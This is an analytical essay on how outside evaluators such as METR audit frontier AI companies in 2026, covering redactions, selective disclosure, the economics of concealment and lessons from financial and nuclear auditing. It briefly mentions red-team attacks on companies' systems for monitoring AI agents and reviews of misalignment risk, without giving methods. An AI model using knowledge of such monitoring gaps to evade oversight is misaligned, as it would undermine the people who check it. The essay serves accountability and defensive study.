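Access to underlying material sometimes exposes an error. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small, and its questions too coarse and poorly framed, to provide much evidence about the risk. The miscount looks more like carelessness than deceit, but someone with only the summary would have had little chance of noticing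 it.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. Some of that evidence existed only because Anthropic had released the model. If a company never releases a model, there is no public experience of it to check the company's account against.

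The same report relied substantially on internal test suites, monitoring and the survey, none of which Anthropic published in full. METR (2026) examined the report's argument closely but did not review whether leaving this material out was appropriate.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, was about AI agents working inside companies, so it had to cover more than public models. The four participants (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) decided which internal models to present as their most capable. They also answered a questionnaire about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

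Asking for the most capable model makes sense because if it can't do something dangerous, weaker models probably can't either, so the evaluator doesn't have to test them all. But the company decides which model is strongest, and the best model for hacking may not be the best for long research projects. A weaker model may also be more dangerous if it behaves worse or has wider permissions. The assessment would also miss any model that finished training a week after it closed. METR designed the exercise to be repeated and tentatively planned another round for late 2026, which would help with this last problem.

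Any company could leave the pilot without the public finding out, as long as it left before approving the use of its non-public information. METR wrote each company's private report before that approval, so a company could read METR's assessment and leave if it didn't like it.

If six companies took part in such an exercise and the two with the worst private reports left, the published report would cover only the four that were content to stay, and readers might take it for a picture of the industry. Nobody reading METR's report can tell whether a fifth company started the pilot. Chatbot Arena had the same problem with model variants that companies tested and then dropped, but here a whole company would be missing.

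The four companies that stayed could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It said that companies had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" without any note in the text. So even where there is no note, companies may have removed material that METR did not consider crucial.

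METR also acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected the pilot's design and decisions made along the way. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases it held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". This is ordinary caution if METR held flattering claims to the same standard, but readers can't check whether it did.

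One reader of METR's summary commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This was a fair description of the pilot. It may become less true now that six companies have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, but they can still look for lenient ones.

The pilot improved on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit some reports to companies for approval. This time the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR stood by its conclusions, but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

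### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Later in the year, METR got a much closer look at a single company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI research there. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models), which it used mostly to analyse data.

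METR interviewed about 15 employees and looked at staffing data and employee surveys (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It called its access to internal data "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The data included training metrics, the computing power used for training in each domain, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a model that did not yet exist.

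With so many kinds of evidence, it is difficult for a company to make up test scores, because they would have to be consistent with its compute records, its headcount and what 15 employees said. Leaving out a project is easier, because if it appears in none of the records, they won't contradict the omission. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could also decline individual requests, although METR got more than it had expected.

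METR neither requested nor received access to run the unreleased models, so it took Anthropic's test scores for them as given. In the spring pilot, METR had been able to run the internal models itself but had seen less of the company.

METR measured progress partly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had earlier put the acceleration at about 1.7 times and that newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. With public models alone, someone could still argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. That argument is hard to sustain when the internal models are included. The released models were genuine and their scores may all have been right, but they did not show how capable Anthropic's internal models were.

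Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

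The public evidence leaves a lot open:

| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The interval in the first row covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternatives in the second row fitted the data about equally well. METR thought the figure in the last row might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. An outsider with only these figures could reasonably believe that Anthropic had barely accelerated or that it was moving almost three times as fast.

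Mowshowitz thinks METR implies that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, since METR saw everything and still settled on about two. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

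Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, had warned about this kind of arrangement six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell the rigorous ones from the friendly ones, and a company can hire the friendly ones. Cotra also thinks most of what AI companies now say about the risk of losing control of AI is too vague to verify or disprove, so evaluators should spend their time producing evidence.

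Cotra's example of good practice was METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Cotra thought METR published enough for a careful reader to interpret the events about as well as the investigators could. The Anthropic assessment fell well short of that, even though METR had extraordinary access.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it told its evaluators. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models up to 15 July. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems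 plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate that, by one leading indicator, research was going 1.97 times as fast. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about this. If the best estimate is 1.97 and its error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is modest given how widely the later estimates varied, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high would lower that chance somewhat, but "not yet" would still be a confident way to describe odds that are close to even.

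The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration has two parts. Overall progress must be going, or about to go, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI. So a public statement that the figure is below two could lead a reader to think that Anthropic had not reached its threshold.

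In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment, believed it already had.

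None of this makes the public sentence false. Anthropic's central estimate was below two, and an honest person summarising it in a few words might have written the same thing. The public report also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). But the private version contained a doubt that readers of the public one needed to know about, and they learned of it only because Anthropic had shown that version to METR. They did not learn of it until METR's review came out on 5 November, 12 weeks after the public report and 16 weeks after the date that the report covered.

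### Why companies withhold, and what they volunteer

The companies have serious reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company described its redactions for the November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds.

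This reason is partly self-interested, but it is also a safety argument. If the danger is that AI research is speeding up too much, publishing evidence that shows how to speed it up could increase the danger. But the same evidence would best allow outsiders to judge how large the danger is. Showing it to an evaluator but not to the public is a reasonable compromise, as long as people can trust the evaluator.

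Sharing secrets with evaluators has risks too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company deciding whether to share its training data also has to consider the risk of future attacks.

Anthropic has also disclosed things that make it look bad. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August report revealed that filters meant to stop a model helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered contractor chats for eleven months. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and revealed an internal system called Model 2, which it had no plans to release and which outsiders would have struggled to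 discover.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is moderately positive about these disclosures, assuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". The disclosures suggest that Anthropic was not trying to hide every embarrassing fact, but they can't establish that the list is complete, because a company might admit to several moderate problems and keep quiet about a severe one.

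Evaluators' access has widened considerably. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researcher worked inside the company with access to its internal systems, according to METR (2026). In October, METR published a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, done with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both tests uncovered new vulnerabilities. Evaluators who attack a system directly don't have to trust the company's description of how well it works.

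That same month, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six people received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company cannot veto publication of their analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out five days after the announcement, but the reviewers had agreed to do it earlier, under the older terms. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could redact any part of the review or veto it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, readers can learn that a company did not use its veto only when a review is published.

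A company that gives one evaluator wider access may still refuse another. Anthropic decided not to give the UK government's AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Under a voluntary arrangement, that decision was the company's to make, and a company can also grant wide access to one model and refuse it for the next.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR's arrangement with Anthropic gives only the appearance of oversight. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges replies that a bank can't throw its supervisor out, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR also has only about 35 employees, has acknowledged that some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and accepts free tokens that would be expensive to buy. Gyges also traces part of METR's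 funding to a donor whose main backers have invested in Anthropic.

The point about removal is the strongest of these, and METR's own account of the spring pilot supports it. Size is also a limit, since two and a half people cannot inspect a company of thousands in eleven weeks. METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, corrected its survey count and suggested that the company had passed a threshold it said it had not reached, so the charge that METR is too friendly to criticise Anthropic fits the record less well. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive without free tokens. But it could not do this work without access, which only the companies can give.

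### Which parts of a declaration these exercises tested

Most of these exercises tested only part of what makes a declaration trustworthy, and they tested different parts:

| Exercise | Completeness | Authenticity | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | Not tested | OpenAI's assurances | Not tested beyond one model |
| Sabotage report reviews, October 2025 and March 2026 | Public version compared with the private one | Partly, through METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 | Not tested |
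| Review of research automation, May 2026 | Not tested | Survey summary checked, one error found | Survey criticised as too small |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Not tested; companies named their strongest models | METR ran the models, but companies said which they were | Strongest models only |
| Attacks on monitoring systems, March and October 2026 | Not tested | Tested directly | Only the systems attacked |
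| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Assessment at Anthropic, November 2026 | Partly, through varied records and interviews | Records compared with one another; no models run | Partly, by including unreleased models |

The November assessment came closest to testing whether the records were complete, because an engineer might mention a missing model. But METR spoke to about 15 people at a company that employs thousands, and Anthropic could refuse its requests. If Anthropic had left a model out of the data and none of those people had mentioned it, METR would have had little reason to ask about it.

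## Does a company have reason to declare honestly?

In most AI audits, a company's reasons for honesty depend largely on how likely it is to be caught hiding something and how much it would then lose. Economists have an argument that a company will disclose everything even if no law requires it to, because people assume the worst about whatever it leaves out, but this holds under assumptions that AI audits rarely satisfy.

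### Why silence can look like bad news

Suppose many companies have each tested a model for safety, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company can publish its score or say nothing, but it cannot publish a false one. Customers pay more for a model they think is safer.

If no company published, customers would assume that every model had the average score of 50. A company with a score of 80 would do better by publishing it, and so would every other company above 50. The companies still silent would then have scores between 0 and 50, so customers would lower their guess to 25. Every company above 25 would then want to publish, which would lower the guess to 12.5, and so on. In the end, only a company that scored 0 would have nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

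Being vague doesn't help a company either. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a box that can hold 100 apples. If the seller says the box has at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". By the same reasoning, if an AI company says its model refuses "over 90%" of dangerous requests, readers should assume the true figure is barely over 90%.

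Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves the result more generally, for a salesman or a regulated firm that chooses which data to show. A seller can always reveal everything, so it never has to accept less than its product is worth. Rational buyers are right on average, so one seller could get more than its product is worth only if another got less. Since no seller has to accept less, none can gain by hiding data.

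Grossman asked whether laws that compel disclosure add anything to laws against lying. Under his assumptions they don't, even if the seller is a monopolist with no repeat customers. If the same were true of AI companies, an auditor could check whatever a company declared and treat every omission as bad news, and the company would soon declare what it had left out.

### When silence could mean several things

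Unravelling requires that the audience can verify what a company discloses, that disclosure is free, and that the audience knows the company has something to disclose.

An auditor can often verify that a test result is genuine. But Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can also, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." For an AI auditor, verifying that statement is the completeness problem, so the model assumes the buyer can do what real auditors find hardest.

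Disclosure can also harm a company by giving away trade secrets or helping attackers. Suppose that publishing a safety score harms a company as much as a 10-point drop in the score would. Companies that scored below 20 will then stay silent. A company that scored exactly 20 gains nothing by publishing, because it is left with the equivalent of 10, which is also the average score of the silent companies. If the harm varies, a company with a score of 90 and an unusually valuable secret may legitimately stay silent too, but companies with bad scores can then claim to be silent for the same reason.

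The audience may also be unsure whether the company has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One answer is that a silent manager may not have the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result says nothing, and buyers cannot tell this seller from one whose test was inconclusive.

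Even a little doubt about whether a company has tested its model can greatly affect what it discloses. Suppose customers think there is a chance *p* that a company has tested its model. Silent companies then include those with no score, whose models would average 50, and those hiding a low one. A company hides any score below the average for this group. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the cut-off is 100*s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the square root of 1 − *p*.

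| Chance that the company has a score | It hides any score below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41 |
| 75% | 33 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

Even if customers are 99% sure that a company has tested its model, the worst 9% of results stay hidden, and those are the ones an auditor most needs to see.

An auditor can reduce doubt about a company's declaration by asking whether the company ran a particular test and looking for traces, such as the computing time the test used. But a company that expects a bad result can avoid running the test and then truthfully say it has nothing to declare. Requiring companies to run the test, as well as disclose it, removes that excuse.

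### Showing the successes

A company with many models or test results can disclose some and withhold others. Shin (1994), in *News Management and the Value of Firms*, observes that people with private information often avoid lying but choose which news to release. Shin (2003), in *Disclosures and Asset Returns*, models this for a firm with several projects, and Shin (2006), in *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift*, extends the model.

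Each project in the model succeeds with probability *r*. Partway through, the manager has learned each project's result with probability θ, and can show investors any known result but cannot invent one. Full disclosure is never stable, because if investors trusted the manager to report every failure, they would assume an unmentioned project was unfinished, and the manager could raise the share price by leaving out failures. Investors come to expect this. In the outcome Shin concentrates on, the manager reveals every success and no failures, which Shin calls the "sanitization strategy". Shin admits that this is a caricature and that more complicated outcomes are possible.

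Investors who know how many projects there are can still learn something from what is missing. The chance that an undisclosed project is a success is (*r* − θ*r*)/(1 − θ*r*). Suppose an auditor knows that a company has ten models, each with an 80% chance of being safe, and the company shows that seven are safe. What the auditor should think of the other three depends on how much the company knows about its own models:

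| Chance that the company knows whether a given model is safe | Chance that each undisclosed model is safe | Chance that at least one of the three is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 70% |
| 80% | 44% | 91% |
| 90% | 29% | 98% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

An auditor who ignored the company's motives would put the last column at 49% in every row. If the company knows everything about its models and the auditor knows this, the auditor can conclude that every missing model is unsafe. The company then gains nothing by hiding models, as in the unravelling argument.

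All this changes if the auditor doesn't know how many models there are. Suppose the auditor thinks the company is equally likely to have seven models or ten, and the company knows which are safe and shows only those. The chance of seeing exactly seven safe models is 21% if there are seven (0.8⁷) and 20% if there are ten (120 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2³). So seeing seven safe models should only lower the auditor's estimate of the chance that there are ten from 50% to 49%, and if there are ten, the company is hiding three unsafe ones. Milgrom suggested studying the case where nobody can verify how many data items a seller has, but did not pursue it.

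Milgrom studied a buyer who has time to take in only a few of the seller's data items. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. An auditor with a week to test three of a company's twelve models is in a similar position. If safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the lowest of the three is 80, a sceptical auditor should expect the other nine to average 40. That average is a useful correction, but it won't identify a dangerous model.

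### Are people suspicious enough?

Even when all the other conditions for unravelling hold, people must also treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether they do in a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or had not disclosed.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they said they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

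Even a small share of trusting customers can give low-scoring companies a reason to stay silent. In the earlier example, companies have scores from 0 to 100. If a fifth of customers assume that any silent company is average, the rest correctly guess the silent companies' average score, and the price reflects the average guess, then every company that scored below about 17 does better by staying silent. On average, customers then value these companies as if they had scored about 17, when their true average is about 8.

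Professional auditors are probably more suspicious than the players in a laboratory game. But they may get less feedback, because nobody learns from an omission that goes undiscovered. Customers and journalists who read only the auditor's summary may not realise anything is missing.

Companies seem to find it worthwhile to delay bad news, even though investors are experienced and have money at stake. George Mason University's *Nothing to see here* (2025) describes research on how much different sources contribute to price discovery, the process by which information reaches share prices. The contribution of press releases fell from an average of 27% in good years to 3% in bad times. Min Shen, one of the researchers, says that companies delay bad news "until they are forced to disclose in mandatory SEC filings". Managers became somewhat less inclined to withhold bad news after the 2008 financial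 crisis, but the gap between good and bad times hardly changed.

### How likely must detection be?

The risk of detection might make a company honest even if suspicion alone doesn't. Suppose a company gains *b* if it hides something undetected and loses *F* if it is caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, its expected gain from hiding is (1 − *p*)*b* and its expected loss is *pF*, so the expected loss is larger once *p* is greater than *b*/(*b* + *F*). Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state deciding whether to break an arms control treaty.

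Suppose a company can gain $200 million by hiding a failed safety test and launching a model on time. The table shows how likely detection must be to deter the company from hiding the test. In the middle column, the company forfeits the $200 million if it is caught, as in the formula. In the last column, it keeps the money even if caught, because it has already earned it, so the threshold is *b*/*F*.

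| Loss if detected | Detection needed, gain forfeited | Detection needed, gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 99.5% | Cannot deter |
| $20 million | 91% | Cannot deter |
| $400 million | 33% | 50% |
| $2 billion | 9% | 10% |

With a $1 million fine, an auditor would have to catch nearly every omission to deter a company, and even a perfect auditor would not deter one that keeps its gains after being caught. If the company would lose $2 billion, an auditor who catches one omission in ten is enough. A larger penalty can therefore substitute for better detection, but only if the company believes it would really pay it.

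New York City's hiring law, which carries a maximum fine of $547,500 a year, probably gives employers far too little reason to disclose a bad bias audit. If posting one would expose an employer to a $5 million lawsuit, the city would have to catch about 90% of the employers that withheld one to make withholding more expensive than posting. City officials found one problem where the State Comptroller's staff found at least 17, which suggests a detection rate closer to 6%. Audits that employers never posted are presumably harder to find.

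Whether a company gains by hiding a model also depends on how soon the auditor finds it. Avenhaus considers a violator whose gain grows until an inspector discovers the violation. If a hidden model earns a company $200 million a year and the penalty is $50 million, the company profits if the model stays hidden for more than three months. An annual audit would not deter the company even if it were certain to find the model, but the same audit every two months would.

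False accusations weaken deterrence because they reduce the reward for honesty. Suppose a company caught hiding something loses $2 billion, but an honest company has a 20% chance of being falsely accused and losing $500 million. Honesty then costs $100 million on average, and the detection rate needed to deter hiding rises from 9% to 14%. This is one reason for auditors to give a company time to explain a discrepancy before they call it concealment.

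The formula applies only to a company that knows what it has and decides to hide it. A company that has lost track of a model isn't weighing gains and losses, but a penalty for careless omissions could still encourage it to keep better records.

### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

An auditor can't look everywhere, so the chance of detection depends partly on whether the company can guess where the auditor will look. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone who may want to break the rules is obeying them.

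Avenhaus applies such a model to ticket inspectors on public transport in Munich. If they checked everyone, everyone would pay, and the inspectors would cost money without collecting any fines, so the operator would want to cut back. But if it stopped checking, people would stop paying. Since each side could exploit a fixed choice by the other, the stable solution is to check passengers at random, just often enough that dodging the fare costs as much on average as paying it. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, inspectors should check 5% of passengers.

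Munich's inspections were about as frequent as the model recommends, but a newspaper reported in 1997 that the fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason is that the checks were not truly random, because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors and avoided them. An AI company that recognises an auditor's account or prompts has the same advantage.

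Suppose a company has ten research teams, any of which might be running an undeclared model, and an auditor has time to investigate two. If the auditor always investigates the same two, the company can put the model in one of the other eight, where the chance of detection is zero. If the auditor picks two at random, the chance is 20% wherever the model is, and the auditor does no extra work. With a $2 billion loss at stake, a 20% chance is more than twice what is needed to deter the company. With a $1 million fine, picking at random makes no practical difference.

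The auditor needs to keep secret only which teams it will investigate. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how an inspector can benefit from announcing a strategy and committing to it. An auditor could publicly promise to investigate two of the ten teams at random every quarter. The promise deters a company only if the company believes it, so it helps if the auditor can't quietly drop it when money is short or relations with the company are good.

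The choice can give some teams a higher chance than others. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort into areas where cheating is more profitable. If a company would lose $2 billion when caught, a 1% chance of detection deters it from hiding a customer variant worth $20 million, but deterring it from hiding a frontier model worth $1 billion takes a 33% chance.

### Reputation, staff and rivals

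The simple formula counts every loss in *F*, and for a large company the fine may be the smallest of these losses. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises an earlier model in which sellers keep their quality high to protect future profits. Suppose that being trusted earns an AI company an extra $300 million a year in profit, and that a scandal would end this for five years. The company would then lose $1.5 billion in profits on top of the $1 million fine, and the detection rate needed would fall from 99.5% to 12%.

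Concern for its reputation gives a company reason to declare honestly only if customers would find out about a false declaration and care. A company that is close to bankruptcy, or thinks the next model will decide who wins the market, may also put little weight on profits it could lose in five years' time.

Repeated audits make it harder for a company to keep a model hidden. If an auditor has a 5% chance of finding a hidden model each year, the chance of finding it within ten years is about 40%. The auditor can also compare each declaration with earlier ones and ask what happened to a model that is no longer listed. However, an auditor who wants to be invited back may be slower to accuse the company.

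A manager's incentives can also differ from the company's. The manager who signs a false representation might gain a bonus but risk prison, while most of the profit goes to shareholders. If the bonus is $1 million and the manager would pay $20 million to avoid prison, a 5% chance of conviction is enough to deter the manager, even if the company would gain from the lie. But prosecutors usually have to prove that the manager knew the statement was false, and a company can arrange for the person who signs to know very little.

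Angelucci and Han model corporate crime with separate penalties for employees and firms. Employers in their model write contracts that prevent misconduct, but tolerate it when prevention costs too much. Employees who did the harm can report themselves to the authorities, which raises the question of how much to reduce their punishment and their employer's. An AI company's engineers may likewise know about an omission because they helped make it, so they may need protection from punishment before they will tell an auditor.

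Secrets that many people know are risky to keep. If each person who knows about a hidden model has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, ten such people bring the chance of detection to almost 10%, which is just enough to deter a company facing a $2 billion loss. If the company faced a $1 million fine instead, deterring it would take more than 500 people. The real chance of detection could be much lower, because colleagues influence one another and some may own shares that would fall in value. The company can also limit how many people know.

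Competition can encourage a company to hide problems or to disclose them. A company that fears a rival will launch first has more to gain from hiding a problem that would delay it, but rivals might embarrass it by disclosing more than it does. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several parties that inform the same audience. Under some conditions, when the others reveal more, each party also reveals more if hiding or falsifying information is costly, but reveals less if disclosure itself is costly. When disclosure is costly, the audience can end up worse off after gaining another source of information. AI companies often say that disclosure is costly because it gives away secrets. If that is their main consideration, openness by one company could lead others to disclose less, unless regulators or customers also make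 hiding costly.

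## How do financial audit and nuclear inspection deal with things left off the list?

Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors also start from a list written by the party they are checking. Both professions once spent most of their effort checking that the items on the list were real. A fraud in the 1930s pushed auditors to rely less on what they were shown, and a secret weapons programme in the 1980s did the same for inspectors. Both now look for evidence from other sources that the party being checked cannot easily change.

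### Existence and completeness

A company's accounts make implied claims, which auditors call assertions. Existence is the assertion that everything in the accounts is real, and completeness is the assertion that nothing is missing. To test existence, an auditor picks an item in the accounts, such as a delivery van, and goes to see it. To test completeness, the auditor has to start with evidence from outside the accounts and check that the accounts reflect it. For example, if a supplier's invoice for goods that arrived in December is still unpaid at the end of the year, it should appear among the company's debts.

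Completeness is harder to test because nothing in the accounts points the auditor to what is missing. Suppose a company owes money to 100 suppliers but lists only 90. An auditor who checks all 90 will find every one correct and learn nothing about the other ten. An auditor who knows about the company's bank account can start from the bank's records instead. If the company paid each supplier once in January, checking 20 of those payments at random against the list gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one unlisted supplier.

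Companies like to exaggerate their assets and hide their debts, so auditors worry most about whether the listed assets exist and whether the list of debts is complete. For an AI company, a dangerous model is more like a debt, because the company may want to leave it off the list.

According to *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems do audit work, auditors start with files from the client or from outsiders such as banks and customers, and these files may contain errors or leave out something essential. A human auditor works out what is missing and asks for it. The benchmark gives the AI system a fixed set of files and no way to request more, so a high score would not show that the system could obtain a missing record.

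Digital records have the same weakness. A signature on a log can show that nobody has altered it since the company signed it, but the company could first delete ten of 1,000 entries and sign the remaining 990. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats completeness as a separate requirement from integrity, and proposes testing audit methods on logs that someone has trimmed and signed again.

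Numbering records in sequence makes some omissions easy to detect. If a company numbers its invoices, a jump from 4,017 to 4,019 shows that one is missing. Software that schedules jobs on a company's chips often numbers them too, but the company could run some jobs on a second system the auditor doesn't know about.

### What a signed statement is worth

Auditors also ask managers to confirm in writing things that are hard to check. Under the international auditing standard ISA 580, managers must sign a statement that they have recorded every transaction and given the auditor all the relevant information.

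XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580*, the New Zealand version of the standard, treats written representations as necessary evidence but never sufficient on their own. Even a reliable letter doesn't reduce the amount of other evidence the auditor needs. But the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580 Written representations*, an older British version, acknowledges that auditors can't judge from other evidence alone whether managers have met these responsibilities. If managers refuse to sign, or the auditor concludes that the letter is unreliable, the auditor must decline to give an opinion.

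This makes sense because a refusal is much more informative than a signature. Suppose 5% of companies are hiding something, and 90% of those sign, compared with 99% of honest companies. A signature lowers the chance that a company is hiding something only from 5% to 4.6%, but a refusal raises it to 34%.

OpenAI's assurances to METR about how it trained GPT-5 resembled such a letter, but METR had few other ways to check those facts. A financial auditor could not have relied on the assurances alone.

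### Asking someone outside the company

Until the late 1930s, American auditors could check a company's goods and its customers' debts largely from the company's own paperwork. The president of McKesson & Robbins, a large drug company, took advantage of this. He called himself F. Donald Coster, but he was Philip Musica, a convicted swindler. He and his brothers invented a trade in crude drugs and forged the documents to support it. The company reported about $87 million of assets for 1937, but about $19 million of that did not exist, including roughly $10 million in goods and $9 million in customers' debts.

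The auditor, Price Waterhouse, had neither inspected the goods nor written to the customers, because the profession did not require it. The fraud came to light in December 1938, after the company's treasurer began asking questions. The next year, American accountants made it normal practice to observe stock-taking and to ask customers directly what they owed. These checks are still so central that when the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditors, gives examples of common restrictions on an audit, it names these two, as PCAOB's *AI 23* notes. (AI here stands for "auditing interpretation".)

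Musica's fraud was to list items that didn't exist. Asking outsiders to confirm listed items does little to reveal unlisted ones. To test whether a list is complete, auditors might ask a bank about every account and loan it has for the company, or write to a supplier that the company says it owes nothing.

Confirmation also fails if the answer doesn't come from the outsider. Wirecard, a German payments company, reported €1.9 billion that trustees supposedly held at two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020, both banks said that the documents confirming the money were forged and that Wirecard was not a customer. Wirecard's auditor, EY, refused to sign the 2019 accounts, and the company filed for insolvency a week later. EY had approved the accounts in earlier years, when much of the money was supposedly in Singapore. For those years, it reportedly relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee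 instead of asking the Singapore bank directly.

Brundage and colleagues present Wirecard as a lesson about auditors who depend too much on a few large clients. That dependence may partly explain the failure, but an auditor without it could also accept a forged letter that arrived through the client.

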